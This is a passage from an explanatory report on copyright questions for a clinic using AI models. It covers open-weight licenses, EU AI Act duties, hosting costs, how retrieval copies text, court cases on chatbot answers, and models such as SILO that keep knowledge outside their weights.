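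Open-weight licenses usually offer nothing comparable. The widely used MIT license provides the software "as is" and disclaims any warranty that it does not infringe anyone's rights. The Apache 2.0 license has a similar disclaimer. It allows a company that redistributes the software to offer a warranty or indemnity, but only on its own behalf. Reed Smith says that Kimi's modified MIT license also disclaims liability. So if the clinic downloads the model for free and a publisher sues, the clinic probably cannot pass the cost on to Moonshot.

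Managed inference can fill part of this gap. Cooley notes that companies that run open-weight models for customers may offer contractual protections and support. The clinic could then get this help without using a proprietary model, but it would again be sending its questions to an outside company.

Fine-tuning puts more of the responsibility on the clinic. If it trains a downloaded model on the handbook and the model later reproduces a dosing paragraph, the clinic made the training copies, chose how often to repeat them and ran the model that produced the paragraph. The original developer may never have seen the book. Responsibility is less clear if fine-tuning causes the model to output a passage from a different book that the developer had trained on. The developer put the text into the weights, but the clinic's changes made it easier to extract, and the clinic's machine generated the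 copy. A US publisher could sue the clinic directly over that copy, but would need a separate legal theory to hold the developer liable.

The clinic can take some precautions of its own. Cooley recommends human review of outputs, documentation and technical safeguards. Because the clinic has the text of the handbook, it can build a filter that flags answers with long passages matching that text. It cannot do the same for every other book the model may have memorized, because it does not have their texts.

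### What the EU AI Act requires of open models

According to Cooley, the EU AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from certain requirements to prepare technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on them, but not from its copyright duties. The developer must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from text and data mining, and must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

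An open-weight model qualifies for the exemption only if its license allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, so custom restrictions on commercial use could disqualify it. The exemption also does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to make it comply.

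Complying with the Act does not excuse copyright infringement. The Munich court rejected Suno's argument that the duties only make sense if developers may offer models in the EU without having licensed everything they trained on. It said that the training summary exists to help copyright owners enforce their rights, and noted that, under the EU's code of practice, following the code does not amount to complying with copyright law. A summary could be a handbook publisher's first sign that a developer used a dataset containing its book.

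The clinic does not take on these duties by using a model. Fine-tuning could make it a provider under the Act, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Fine-tuning on one handbook would use far less.

### Whether open models should have a safe harbor

A safe harbor is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. A safe harbor for open models could remove liability for the copies inside published weights, while keeping developers liable for unlawful training and users liable for infringing outputs.

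The best argument against increasing developers' liability for publishing weights is that people outside the large companies benefit from having them. In research on memorization, for example, Cooper and colleagues could measure how much of each book Llama contained because Meta had published the weights, whereas GEMA had to send Suno's service the same prompt repeatedly. If publishing weights increases a developer's liability, cautious developers will keep them private, and copyright owners will find it harder to discover what the models contain. Small developers would also have more difficulty defending a lawsuit than the largest companies would.

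*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues against special treatment for open models. Atkinson, who was in-house counsel at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, accepts that openness helps researchers repeat experiments and study how models work. But releasing a model for free does not make infringement lawful, and Atkinson finds little evidence that open models benefit society more than closed ones. Some of the largest companies in the industry, such as Meta and Google, publish weights, so openness does not necessarily weaken their position. Any legal problem in a model also passes to everyone who downloads it. Atkinson would limit a safe harbor to non-commercial research that meets strict criteria, which would probably exclude Moonshot.

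Atkinson's argument is most convincing for the copies made during training. If publishing the weights excused those copies, a company that trained on pirated books could escape liability by giving the model away. The argument is less convincing for copies inside the weights, because there the same rule affects developers unequally. Only a developer that publishes its weights distributes those copies, even if a competitor's private model has memorized just as much.

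Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule based on whether a model generates infringing output, not on whether its weights contain a copy. Such a rule would treat open-weight and hosted developers alike, and the clinic could download a model without worrying about what its weights contain. But a publisher would then have to sue over outputs, and when the clinic runs downloaded weights, it generates those outputs itself. The clinic knows less than the developer about what the training data contains, and it probably has no indemnity.

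### Cost, privacy and dependence on a provider

For most clinics, the largest open-weight models are too expensive to run in-house. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes and have to fit into the memory of the processors that run the model. Nvidia's B300, a data-center processor, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need six of them. A server with eight would leave some room for the questions and answers being processed.

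If such a server costs $500,000 and lasts four years, it costs $125,000 a year before electricity and staff. Suppose an agent using a hosted model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 5,000 to answer one question. At the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, the input costs 80 cents and the output costs 20 cents, or $1 in total. The clinic would have to ask roughly 125,000 questions a year before the server became cheaper.

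The figures in the JAMA study of OpenEvidence work out to roughly 114 questions per clinician per year. At that rate, 50 doctors would ask about 5,700 questions a year, and the hosted model would cost them about $5,700. Many of the clinicians probably joined partway through, so a regular user would ask more, but even ten times as many questions would cost less than half as much as the server.

Cooley observes that many everyday tasks do not need the most capable models, and a model small enough for a single workstation might cost a few thousand dollars to set up. The clinic would have to test whether the smaller model answers medical questions well enough.

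| | Proprietary hosted model | Open-weight model run by another company | Open-weight model on the clinic's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main cost** | Price per token | Price per token | Hardware, electricity and staff |
| **Who receives the questions** | The provider | The company running the model | Nobody outside the clinic |
| **Who can filter outputs** | The provider | The company running the model | The clinic |
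| **Copyright indemnity** | Often, with conditions | Possibly | Usually none |
| **Who can withdraw the model** | The provider | That company, but the clinic can switch to another | The clinic |

Privacy is a better reason than cost for a clinic to run its own model. Doctors' questions may contain details about patients, and a hosted model sends these to an outside company. A contract can restrict what the provider does with them, but a lawsuit can force the provider to keep data it would otherwise delete. In 2025 the court in *In re OpenAI* ordered the company to do this with ChatGPT conversations because they might contain evidence for the publishers. The order did not affect customers who had an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. If the clinic runs the model in-house, the questions can stay there too, but Cooley notes that the clinic then has to secure the system, control access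 and comply with privacy rules itself.

A hosted provider can also raise its prices, change its filters or retire a model that the clinic has tested and relies on. A court can force the provider to withdraw a model, as the Suno order shows. If GEMA provides security, it can enforce the ban on offering Suno's model in Germany before any appeal is over. A clinic with its own copy of the weights could keep using them after an order against the developer. But if the court made the order because the weights contain someone's book, the clinic's copy would contain that book too.

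## Retrieval step by step and the copies it makes

Retrieval lets the clinic use its handbook without training a model on it, but the retrieval system has to hold the full, readable text of every page it might look up. A model's weights usually hold only traces of a book it was trained on.

### One page of the handbook

Suppose the clinic keeps the corpus and index on its own machines, while a hosted model writes the answers. Software extracts the text from the handbook file the clinic bought and splits it into passages, because having the model read the entire handbook for every question would be slow and expensive. The passages usually overlap a little, so that a sentence at a boundary is likely to stay whole in at least one of them. A page on dosing with about 500 words, or 680 tokens, would give four passages if each had 200 tokens and a new one started every 160 tokens. Together they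 would have 800 tokens, so the index would contain 120 tokens of the page twice.

A small model called an embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of perhaps 1,024 numbers. Its developers have trained it to produce similar vectors for passages with similar meanings, so "starting dose" and "initial amount" end up close together although they share no words. When a doctor asks a question, the embedding model turns that into a vector too, and the software measures how similar it is to each stored vector. For vectors of length 1, the usual measure is the dot product: multiply each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other, then add up the results. With only two numbers per vector, the calculation for a question at (0.6, 0.8) looks like this:

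passage A at (0.8, 0.6): 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

passage B at (1, 0): 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

Passage A is the better match. The software selects the few highest-scoring passages, often after combining the scores with keyword search results. It writes these passages into the model's input with an instruction to base the answer on them. The model processes this text as if the doctor had pasted it in, and the answer may quote it, paraphrase it or leave it out.

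| Step | What exists afterwards | How long it usually lasts | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the file | The whole handbook | Years | The clinic |
| Extract the text | A plain-text version of the handbook | Until the clinic deletes it | The clinic |
| Split it | Four overlapping passages from the page | As long as the index | The clinic |
| Compute the vectors | Four lists of numbers | As long as the index | The clinic, but an outside embedding service would also receive the text |
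| Match the question | The best passages, loaded into memory | Less than a second | The clinic |
| Fill the model's input | The same passages, as text and tokens | Seconds in memory, possibly weeks in logs | The model's provider |
| Answer | A quotation or a paraphrase | As long as someone keeps the conversation | The doctor, the clinic and often the provider |

Most of these are plainly copies of the handbook's text. The vectors are harder to classify, since nobody can read 1,024 numbers as prose. But at four bytes per number, a vector takes up about 4 kilobytes, roughly four times as much as the passage it represents, so it has room for the wording. In 2023 a team led by the computer scientist John Morris recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word from their vectors, although longer texts were harder to recover. A keyword index that records the position of every word can also preserve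 the text, because software can put the words back in order. This matters little while the index also contains the readable passages, but it would matter if the clinic deleted them and gave the rest of the index to another clinic.

### Live search, cached pages and private collections

The page can also come from outside the clinic's own files. With live web search, software looks for relevant pages when the question arrives and fetches them from the publishers' sites. Perplexity, a US company that answers questions from the web, maintains that its agents fetch content only when a person requests something specific, and that they neither store it nor train on it, according to *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* (Diab, 2026). Diab points out that fetching a page probably still involves an intermediate copy. Somebody also has to index the web beforehand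 so that the software can find the right page.

A provider can instead visit websites in advance and keep their text in a cached index. This makes answers faster, but the provider holds lasting copies of works from publishers with which it may have no agreement. It may also keep using an article after the publisher has corrected or removed it. One product can combine the two methods, for example by choosing pages from a cached index and then fetching their latest versions.

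The clinic chooses every document in its private corpus and uses no crawler, so robots.txt files are irrelevant and the handbook's purchase terms matter more. The copy may also be harder for a publisher to discover, because nobody outside the clinic can query the system.

### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

*Like Company v. Google*, the case before the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, mainly concerns live web retrieval. Like Company, which runs ad-funded Hungarian web portals, sued Google in Budapest, alleging that the Gemini chatbot used its articles without permission between June 2023 and May 2024. The court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes a dispute over chatbot answers "partially identical" to a publisher's website.

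In the company's own example, recounted in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), one of its portals reported in July 2023 that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini to summarize the site's article about the plan. Gemini described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 meters long, 15 wide and 5 deep, that would hold 1,000 cubic meters of water. It also mentioned critics who feared that the dolphins would not adapt. None of this was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic meters.

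Two of the Hungarian court's four questions were about training, so it mattered where the chatbot's answer came from. Advocate General Szpunar, who saw no evidence of training on the company's articles, presumed that the chatbot had used them to answer questions. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had already called it "highly improbable" that the alleged infringement came from copies made in training. Gemini's design supports this view, since Google built it to fetch web pages for questions about the news, and the user had named both the website and the story. A single article on a regional portal also rarely leaves much trace in a model's weights. Hong, who covered the hearing for Courthouse News, reports that Google's lawyer could not completely rule out memorization but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles.

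The invented pool suggests that Gemini may have used neither source. The question already mentioned the singer, the lake and the dolphins, so a model could have made up the rest. Szpunar's presumption is enough to answer the legal questions, but the Hungarian court still has to decide what happened.

After the hearing, Guadamuz (2026) had objected to a line of questioning from Szpunar. The paper's title, *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, reflects a worry that the case might erase the distinction between what goes into a model and what comes out. The opinion keeps the two apart, with one part on training and another on the chatbot's answers.

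### Unlawful access and recognizable reuse

Like Company relies on the press publishers' right, not on copyright in its articles. The EU's 2019 copyright directive gives news publishers this right, which lets them control whether online services copy their articles or make them available to the public. Szpunar considers retrieval an online use that the right can cover. He adds that the right protects an article's form of expression and not the facts, because it is meant to protect the publisher's investment without giving the publisher a monopoly on the news.

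According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he would find that a chatbot's use of an article falls under the reproduction right if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, in particular by getting around a paywall or another effective barrier to access or scraping. He would find the same if the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original.

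The access test concerns the copy that goes into the system, so it seems to apply even if the answer contains only facts. If a chatbot bypassed a handbook publisher's login page, giving the doctor only the dose would not be a defense. If access was lawful, Szpunar treats the technical copies made during retrieval more leniently, and the answer becomes the main issue.

An answer must meet both parts of the reuse test. One that gives the starting dose in a new sentence may spare a doctor from opening the handbook, but it takes none of the book's expression. A long quotation may be recognizable and still leave the reader needing the rest. An answer that retells the whole dosing section in nearly the same words would probably meet both parts. Rijo reports that, in Szpunar's view, a paraphrase can infringe too. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) take a narrower view of the right in *Preserving balance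 in the EU digital single market*, a study with funding from Google. They argue that summaries fall outside the right if they paraphrase content within "very short extracts", which the directive exempts.

This test is difficult to apply because readers need different things. Some want only the result of a football match, while others need the whole report to learn how the goals came about. The requirement of recognizable expression limits the problem, because a bare result remains free to use however many readers read no further.

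Szpunar sets a higher threshold for making an article available to the public. The article's form of expression generally has to be recognizable in the answers systematically, not just once. GEMA lost its making-available claim against Suno for a similar reason, as a song might take many prompts to appear. Retrieval is more likely to meet the threshold because the system can put the same article into the model's input every time someone asks about it. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues similarly that spreading a model's output through a public interface may count as communication to the public.

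Like Company's own example seems to fail the reuse test, according to Rijo. An answer largely about an imaginary pool is a poor substitute for the article. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the opinion as bad news for Google, but Like Company could still lose its case.

### When the provider is responsible

A user typed the question about dolphins, so Google might argue that the user caused any copying. Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if reusing articles is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter that reuse credibly and effectively. The provider's precautions would then matter more than who pressed the key, which has been a central issue in US cases about volitional conduct.

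The opinion does not specify which measures are enough. KIberblick suggests instructions that discourage quotation, limits on the length of borrowed passages, and a comparison of each answer with its source. The comparison is much easier with retrieval than with memorized text, because the provider only has to check each answer against the few passages the software just added to the model's input.

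Google also argued that publishers who leave their articles freely accessible implicitly agree to this use. Szpunar disagreed. According to Schrepel's *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), he noted that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may also lose visibility in search results. Leaving a site open is therefore weak evidence of consent. Szpunar took a similar position on November 19 in an opinion about a Belgian law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports his view that an online service's reuse of an article already on the web is a separate act that falls within the publisher's exclusive right.

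Schrepel finds a contradiction here. Elsewhere in the opinion on Gemini, Szpunar says that his interpretation leaves publishers in a "strong bargaining position" because chatbots need news to answer questions about it. But a publisher that refuses access risks losing readers from search, while the chatbot can use another publisher's report of the same event. Schrepel also counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The criticism about bargaining power is persuasive for general news but weaker for a specialized handbook that has few substitutes and does not depend on search traffic for sales. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a new robots.txt signal, but KIberblick says it covers training and not retrieval, so it will not solve the publishers' problem.

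The opinion does not bind the judges, who had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation.

### What the opinion means for a handbook

A medical handbook is not a newspaper or a magazine, so its publisher would probably have to rely on ordinary copyright. Szpunar's reasoning could still influence such a case, because the press publishers' right uses the definition of reproduction from the general copyright rules. Ordinary copyright can also apply to a clinic that runs a system for its own staff, whereas the press publishers' right applies only to online services.

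In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU court considered an early system similar to retrieval. A Danish company scanned newspaper articles, converted them to text, searched them for keywords and printed each keyword with the five words on either side. The court held that copying even these 11 words could count as reproduction if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation. EU law excuses some temporary copies that are part of a technical process, but the printout did not qualify because it lasted until someone threw it away. The passages stored in the clinic's index are much longer than 11 words and also last until someone deletes them. The clinic would therefore need permission or another exception for them, even if the copies in the model's input disappear within seconds.

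Publishers of reference works may have a further claim over facts. The EU gives a separate right to those who invest substantially in collecting, checking or presenting the contents of a database. This right can cover repeated and systematic extraction of small parts that harms the owner's legitimate interests. A publisher of dosing tables might use it against a system that answers thousands of questions from those tables without copying a sentence.

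### Retrieval in US courts

In May 2025 the US Copyright Office published a report on generative AI training that also covered retrieval. The Office concluded that retrieval systems make reproductions whether they copy works into a database beforehand or fetch them from an outside source when a user asks a question. In a passage Diab quotes, the Office considers retrieval "less likely to be transformative" when its purpose is to produce summaries or abridged versions of works such as news articles, rather than links.

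Publishers have sued over both the copies made for retrieval systems and the copies that appear in their answers. In *Advance Local v. Cohere*, news and magazine publishers allege that Cohere, which sells AI systems to businesses, copied their articles for its retrieval database. They say that its answers contain full or substantial reproductions, and that people read those answers instead of visiting the publishers' sites. They also bring a trademark claim because some answers attributed invented text to them.

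Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss the publishers' case against Cohere in November 2025. According to Diab, many of the answers in evidence were "nearly identical" to the originals, and one reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes. The judge found the allegations plausible enough for the case to continue, but did not decide whether Cohere infringed or whether the copying was fair use.

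Dow Jones, Britannica and Merriam-Webster make similar claims against Perplexity. In February 2026, Diab pieced together Perplexity's defense from its blog posts. The company says that its answers use publicly reported facts and that any excerpts are limited and do not compete with the original. It says that instances of substantial copying are anomalies the plaintiffs engineered. Diab thinks Perplexity has undermined this defense by promoting its product as a substitute for visiting the sources and by sharing revenue with publishers. The promotion is stronger evidence than the revenue sharing, since a company may pay publishers simply to avoid a lawsuit.

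### When a summary is too similar

A summary that copies no sentences can still infringe if it is substantially similar to protected expression in the source. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit news organization, over summaries of its articles by ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, and many presented the facts as bullet points or short paragraphs. In October he allowed a claim over ChatGPT's summaries of George R. R. Martin's novels to continue, because the summaries included the novels' setting, plot and characters.

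The difference makes sense because a novelist invents the events in a story, while a journalist does not own the events they report. A short summary can therefore take protected material from fiction even if it borrows no phrases. Sag objects that a brief outline is not substantially similar to a finished novel, and that the same reasoning would make Wikipedia's plot summaries infringing. His objection is stronger for a summary of a few sentences than for a detailed account that follows the plot scene by scene.

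A medical handbook is closer to news than to a novel because doses, side effects and interactions are facts. An answer that states those facts in different words should be safe, but one that rewords the handbook's explanation sentence by sentence with synonyms is riskier. In *Nihon v. Comline*, the 1999 appeals court decision that Stein relied on, the court found that most of the English abstracts of Japanese business news at issue were infringing because they followed the originals so closely.

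### The case for summaries as fair use

Even a summary that is substantially similar to its source might be fair use. Diab argues that the publishers' lawsuits focus too narrowly on the first answer. A tool such as Perplexity also compares sources, answers follow-up questions and explains ideas in simpler language, so it automates the search process rather than only abridging articles. Diab compares it to the video recorder in the Supreme Court's 1984 *Sony* decision. People could use the recorder to infringe, but it also had substantial lawful uses. For the copies made inside the system, Diab cites decisions such as *Authors Guild v. Google*, which allowed Google to scan whole books for a search engine that showed only short extracts.

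The argument works better for the copies inside the system than for the answers. Google's book search needed the full text to find anything, and readers could not use the extracts in place of the books. If a retrieval system's answers take little or no expression from their sources, a court could excuse its internal copies for the same reason. But Sony sold recorders and did not operate them, while Perplexity's software fetches the articles and writes the answers. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court focused on the specific use the plaintiff challenged. A court following this approach would ask why Perplexity copied a particular article into a particular answer and give less weight to the tool's other features.

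Diab accepts that evidence of how people use these tools could decide the matter. If most users stop at the first answer, and that answer largely repeats an article, the case for fair use is weak. A Pew Research Center study, mentioned in The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win*, found that people clicked through to other websites 8% of the time when Google showed an AI summary and 15% of the time when it did not. This suggests that summaries reduce visits to publishers' sites. The study does not show whether people clicked less because the summaries copied expression or because they gave the facts, which anyone may repeat. The searches that produced summaries may also have involved different kinds of questions from those that did not.

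The closest US ruling of 2026 is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, since Ross's tool was a retrieval system that generated no text. Anyone could copy the court opinions it searched, but Ross lost because it had trained the matching software on the headnotes. So replacing a model's memory with a search engine does not remove every question about training. Thomson Reuters would have had a stronger claim if the tool had also displayed the headnotes. No US court appears to have decided whether a generative system's retrieved answers are fair use.

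### The articles that came after the training

A dispute over ChatGPT in India shows why it matters which part of a system produced an answer. The news agency Asian News International (ANI) sued OpenAI over training and outputs, and asked the Delhi High Court for an injunction while the case was pending. Justice Amit Bansal refused the injunction in 2026. The ruling is preliminary, and the main case continues.

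ANI submitted ChatGPT answers that it described as substantial copies of its articles. The Decoder reports that the two models involved had been trained on data up to April 2022 and April 2024. Most of the articles dated from August and September 2024, so the weights could not have contained those articles. Bansal took the preliminary view that the similarities came from retrieval, which ANI had not addressed in its claim. ANI had also told the model to reproduce articles "exactly" but did not get a verbatim copy.

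Comparing dates like this can rule out memorization but not retrieval. If ANI had used articles from 2021, their text could have come from the weights, the web or both. A publisher trying to prove memorization should run its tests with web search switched off, and one that objects to retrieval should say so from the start. Bansal left open whether answers produced through retrieval are a communication to the public.

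He was more definite about training, which he tentatively placed under an exception in Indian law for private or personal use, including research, provided that the copies come from lawful sources and not from shadow libraries or paywalled sites accessed without permission. He saw no economic harm to ANI because the two companies work in different sectors. That reasoning may be harder to apply to retrieval, since a chatbot that reports this morning's news provides some of the same service as a news agency.

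### Whether retrieval is the safer design

Companies often present retrieval as the safer choice for copyright because the documents stay out of the weights. If the clinic indexes its handbook instead of fine-tuning a model on it, it creates no new memorized text and can delete the handbook later. But retrieval doesn't change what the developer trained the answering model on or what text remains memorized in its weights.

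The copies in a retrieval system are also easier to prove. Finding out how much of a book a model has memorized takes extensive testing, but the clinic's index contains every passage of the handbook. If the publisher sued, it could ask for the index and find the passages there, and nobody would have to argue about whether a model's weights amount to a copy.

Retrieval also makes verbatim output more likely. Suppose a passage is in the model's input, a doctor asks for its exact wording, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 99.9%. The chance of an exact 50-token quotation is then 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, far above the 0.1% threshold for counting a memorized passage as extracted. The clinic can lower the risk by telling the model to paraphrase and by comparing its answers with the retrieved passages. But a paraphrase can introduce errors, so a quotation may be better for a doctor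 who needs a precise warning.

Unlicensed retrieval may even have a weaker legal defense than unlicensed training. Szpunar and Bansal were both more favorable to training than to retrieval, and the Copyright Office's doubts about retrieved summaries contrast with the rulings on training in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The reasons are similar. Training mostly takes patterns from a text, while retrieval takes the text itself and often uses it for its original purpose of informing a reader.

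Providers may also be liable for what their systems add. The Decoder reports that Munich Regional Court I held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI summaries because the summaries were Google's own content, not search results. A made-up dose attributed to the handbook could harm a patient and the publisher's reputation.

Retrieval has a clear advantage when the deployer can get permission, because the retrieved material has far fewer owners than a model's training data. The clinic needs permission from only one publisher. The license should allow the clinic to store and index the handbook, send passages to the model's provider and show quotations to its doctors, because a right to read the book does not necessarily include any of these.

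## Models built to keep knowledge outside their weights

Even if the clinic licenses the handbook, it still depends on a model that its developer trained on many other people's books. Some researchers have therefore tried to design models whose weights handle language and reasoning, while a separate, editable store holds protected or changing information. Ideally, the weights are trained only on text that no owner could object to.

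Some of these models store knowledge outside their weights as readable text, while others store it as additional numbers set by training. The dispute over whether weights are a copy of the training data also applies to those numbers.

### SILO and its licensed training text

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) proposed managing copyright risk by keeping high-risk text, such as copyrighted books and news, out of a model's weights. They trained the model only on low-risk text and put the high-risk text in a searchable datastore that the model uses only when answering.

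For the low-risk text, the researchers assembled the Open License Corpus, which has 228 billion tokens from 17 sources. It contains public-domain works such as court opinions and old books, code under permissive licenses, and texts such as Wikipedia that anyone may reuse if they credit the source. The researchers left this last group out of their main experiments because it is unclear how a language model would credit a source. Even the public-domain works carry some risk, because a book can be out of copyright in the United States but still protected elsewhere.

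That left about 100 billion tokens, of which 59% were code and 27% were legal text. Only 2.9 billion tokens came from books and 0.2 billion from news. The Pile, a popular training collection that includes Books3, has 47 billion tokens of books.

The researchers compared SILO, their 1.3-billion-parameter model, with Pythia 1.4B, which was trained on the Pile. They measured perplexity, where a score of 12 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. On court documents, SILO scored 5.7 and Pythia 5.6. SILO was slightly better on old books, but on news it scored 23.3 and Pythia 12.0. A model trained on licensed text could therefore match one trained without that restriction on the kinds of writing it had seen, but it fell far behind on others.

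### The nearest-neighbor formula

Min and colleagues tried two ways of using the datastore. One is a simple form of ordinary retrieval. The other is a nearest-neighbor language model, a method from 2020 that changes the model's output directly instead of adding text to its input. It works like this:

1. Before any questions arrive, the software runs the model over every text in the datastore. At each position it saves the vector that the model computes for the preceding words, together with the token that came next.
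2. When the model is writing an answer, the software compares the vector for the text so far with the saved ones and finds the closest matches.
3. The tokens that followed those matches get probabilities, and closer matches count for more.
4. The software mixes these probabilities with the model's own.

The mixture is a weighted average:

p = λ·p_store + (1−λ)·p_model

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the store counts. Suppose a model has written "The usual starting dose is 5" and gives "mg" a probability of only 0.1. The handbook is in the datastore, where similar sentences usually continue with "mg", so the store gives it 0.8. If λ is 0.3, the result is

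p = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31

The token is now three times as likely, although the weights have not changed. If the clinic switches off the datastore, the probability returns to 0.1.

Mixing makes word-for-word copying less likely than placing the passage in the model's input does. If each token of a 50-token passage had a probability of 0.31, the chance of sampling the whole passage would be 0.31⁵⁰, or about 4 in 10²⁶. But software that always picks the most likely token could still copy the passage, because a token with a probability of 0.31 can be the most likely one. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not prevent copying from the datastore.

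### How close SILO came to an unrestricted model

The table gives perplexity (lower is better) for four of the eight kinds of text the researchers used to test the datastore, and the average for all eight.

| Text | SILO, weights only | With retrieved text in the input | With nearest neighbors | Pythia, weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
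| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books3 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, the nearest-neighbor method closed 91% of the gap with Pythia. On ten text classification tasks, it raised SILO's average score from 57.0 to 71.1, compared with 70.8 for Pythia.

The 91% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it averages large wins on news, emails and clinical notes with results on books, where SILO remained far behind Pythia. Clinical notes and emails repeat many set phrases, which probably suits a method that looks for similar openings. SILO also had a separate datastore for each test, drawn from the same kind of text, while Pythia had none. When the researchers gave Pythia a datastore, it improved too and beat SILO again. They traced most of the remaining gap to SILO's weights, not to its ability to find relevant passages.

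"SILO Language Models" tests what happens when an owner withdraws a work. With six Harry Potter novels in the datastore, SILO's average perplexity on the remaining one fell from 17.4 to 12.9. Without the six novels it was 16.5, so removing them eliminated most of the improvement.

Min and colleagues expected that keeping copyrighted works in a removable datastore would strengthen a fair-use defense. That looks less likely now, because the datastore contains the full text of the works, and courts and officials have so far been more favorable to training than to retrieval. SILO's design makes more sense for a deployer like the clinic if the clinic licenses the one book in its datastore and wants a model whose training raises few copyright questions.

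### Models that learn to look facts up

SILO's model did not use its datastore during training. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to look up facts from the start. If the training text gives Napoleon's date of birth, software records the fact in a database as a person, a relation ("birth date") and a value, then inserts a lookup into the text just before the date. The date itself does not count toward the training error, so the model learns to write the query and continue from the result but isn't trained to recall the date. Goldfish loss also leaves tokens out of the training error, but it doesn't specifically target facts.

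The database held 54.6 million entries from Wikipedia. In one test, models wrote short biographies and were scored on the share of statements that a trusted source supported. A model with 382 million parameters scored 31.9 using the database, compared with 14.0 for the same model trained normally and 34.0 for Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger. Its score fell to 12.8 when the database was switched off.

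Using a slightly smaller model, Zhao and colleagues compared their method with ordinary retrieval, which placed four Wikipedia articles in the input. Their method scored higher on biographies (23.9 to 20.1) but lower on completing sentences with a missing fact (58.7 to 75.8). A full article covers more than a list of short entries. The entries also cannot hold an explanation, such as why a patient with kidney disease needs a lower dose.

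*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed entries with short pieces of text copied from the source, each linked to its document. The model outputs a special marker instead of writing a query, and the software uses the model's internal vector at that point to find the best match. With about 240 million such pieces from Wikipedia, a 360-million-parameter model scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 1.3.

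Feldman and colleagues note that the small model's score of 21.7 is in line with GPT-4o mini's and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, though both of those models are far larger. The comparison favors the small model because it could use its store, while the benchmark's designers meant to measure what models can recall from their weights. With the store switched off, the small model scored 0.5.

Both methods build the database from the training text. *KARLA* (2026) describes a method for users who already have a database and want the model to answer from it. The method generates training examples from that database, which might suit a clinic with its own tables of approved doses.

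These designs move facts out of the weights, but the wording around the facts matters more for copyright. The model still trains on that wording, which the handbook's publisher owns. Leaving out the facts may interrupt word-for-word recall, as Goldfish loss does, but neither group reports testing this. A developer would still need a legal defense for the copies made for training. In the European Union, a database of facts taken from a publisher's tables could also raise a claim under the separate database right.

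### Memory made of learned numbers

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) kept the extra knowledge as parameters. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, then kept splitting each group into 16 smaller ones, for four levels in all. They assigned blocks of parameters to the groups and trained each block only on the documents in its group. When a question arrives, software finds the matching groups and adds their blocks to a small general model.

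In one test, a model with 160 million parameters used 18 million more from a memory bank of 4.6 billion. Its score on tasks that need specific knowledge rose from 34.1% to 40.3%, almost matching the score of an ordinary model with 410 million parameters. Some of the gain came from extra training, but adding a single general-purpose block of the same size raised the score to only 35.7%. The largest gains were on rare facts. For the chemical elements mentioned least often in the training data, a 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the right atomic number 17% of the time without the memory bank and 83% with it.

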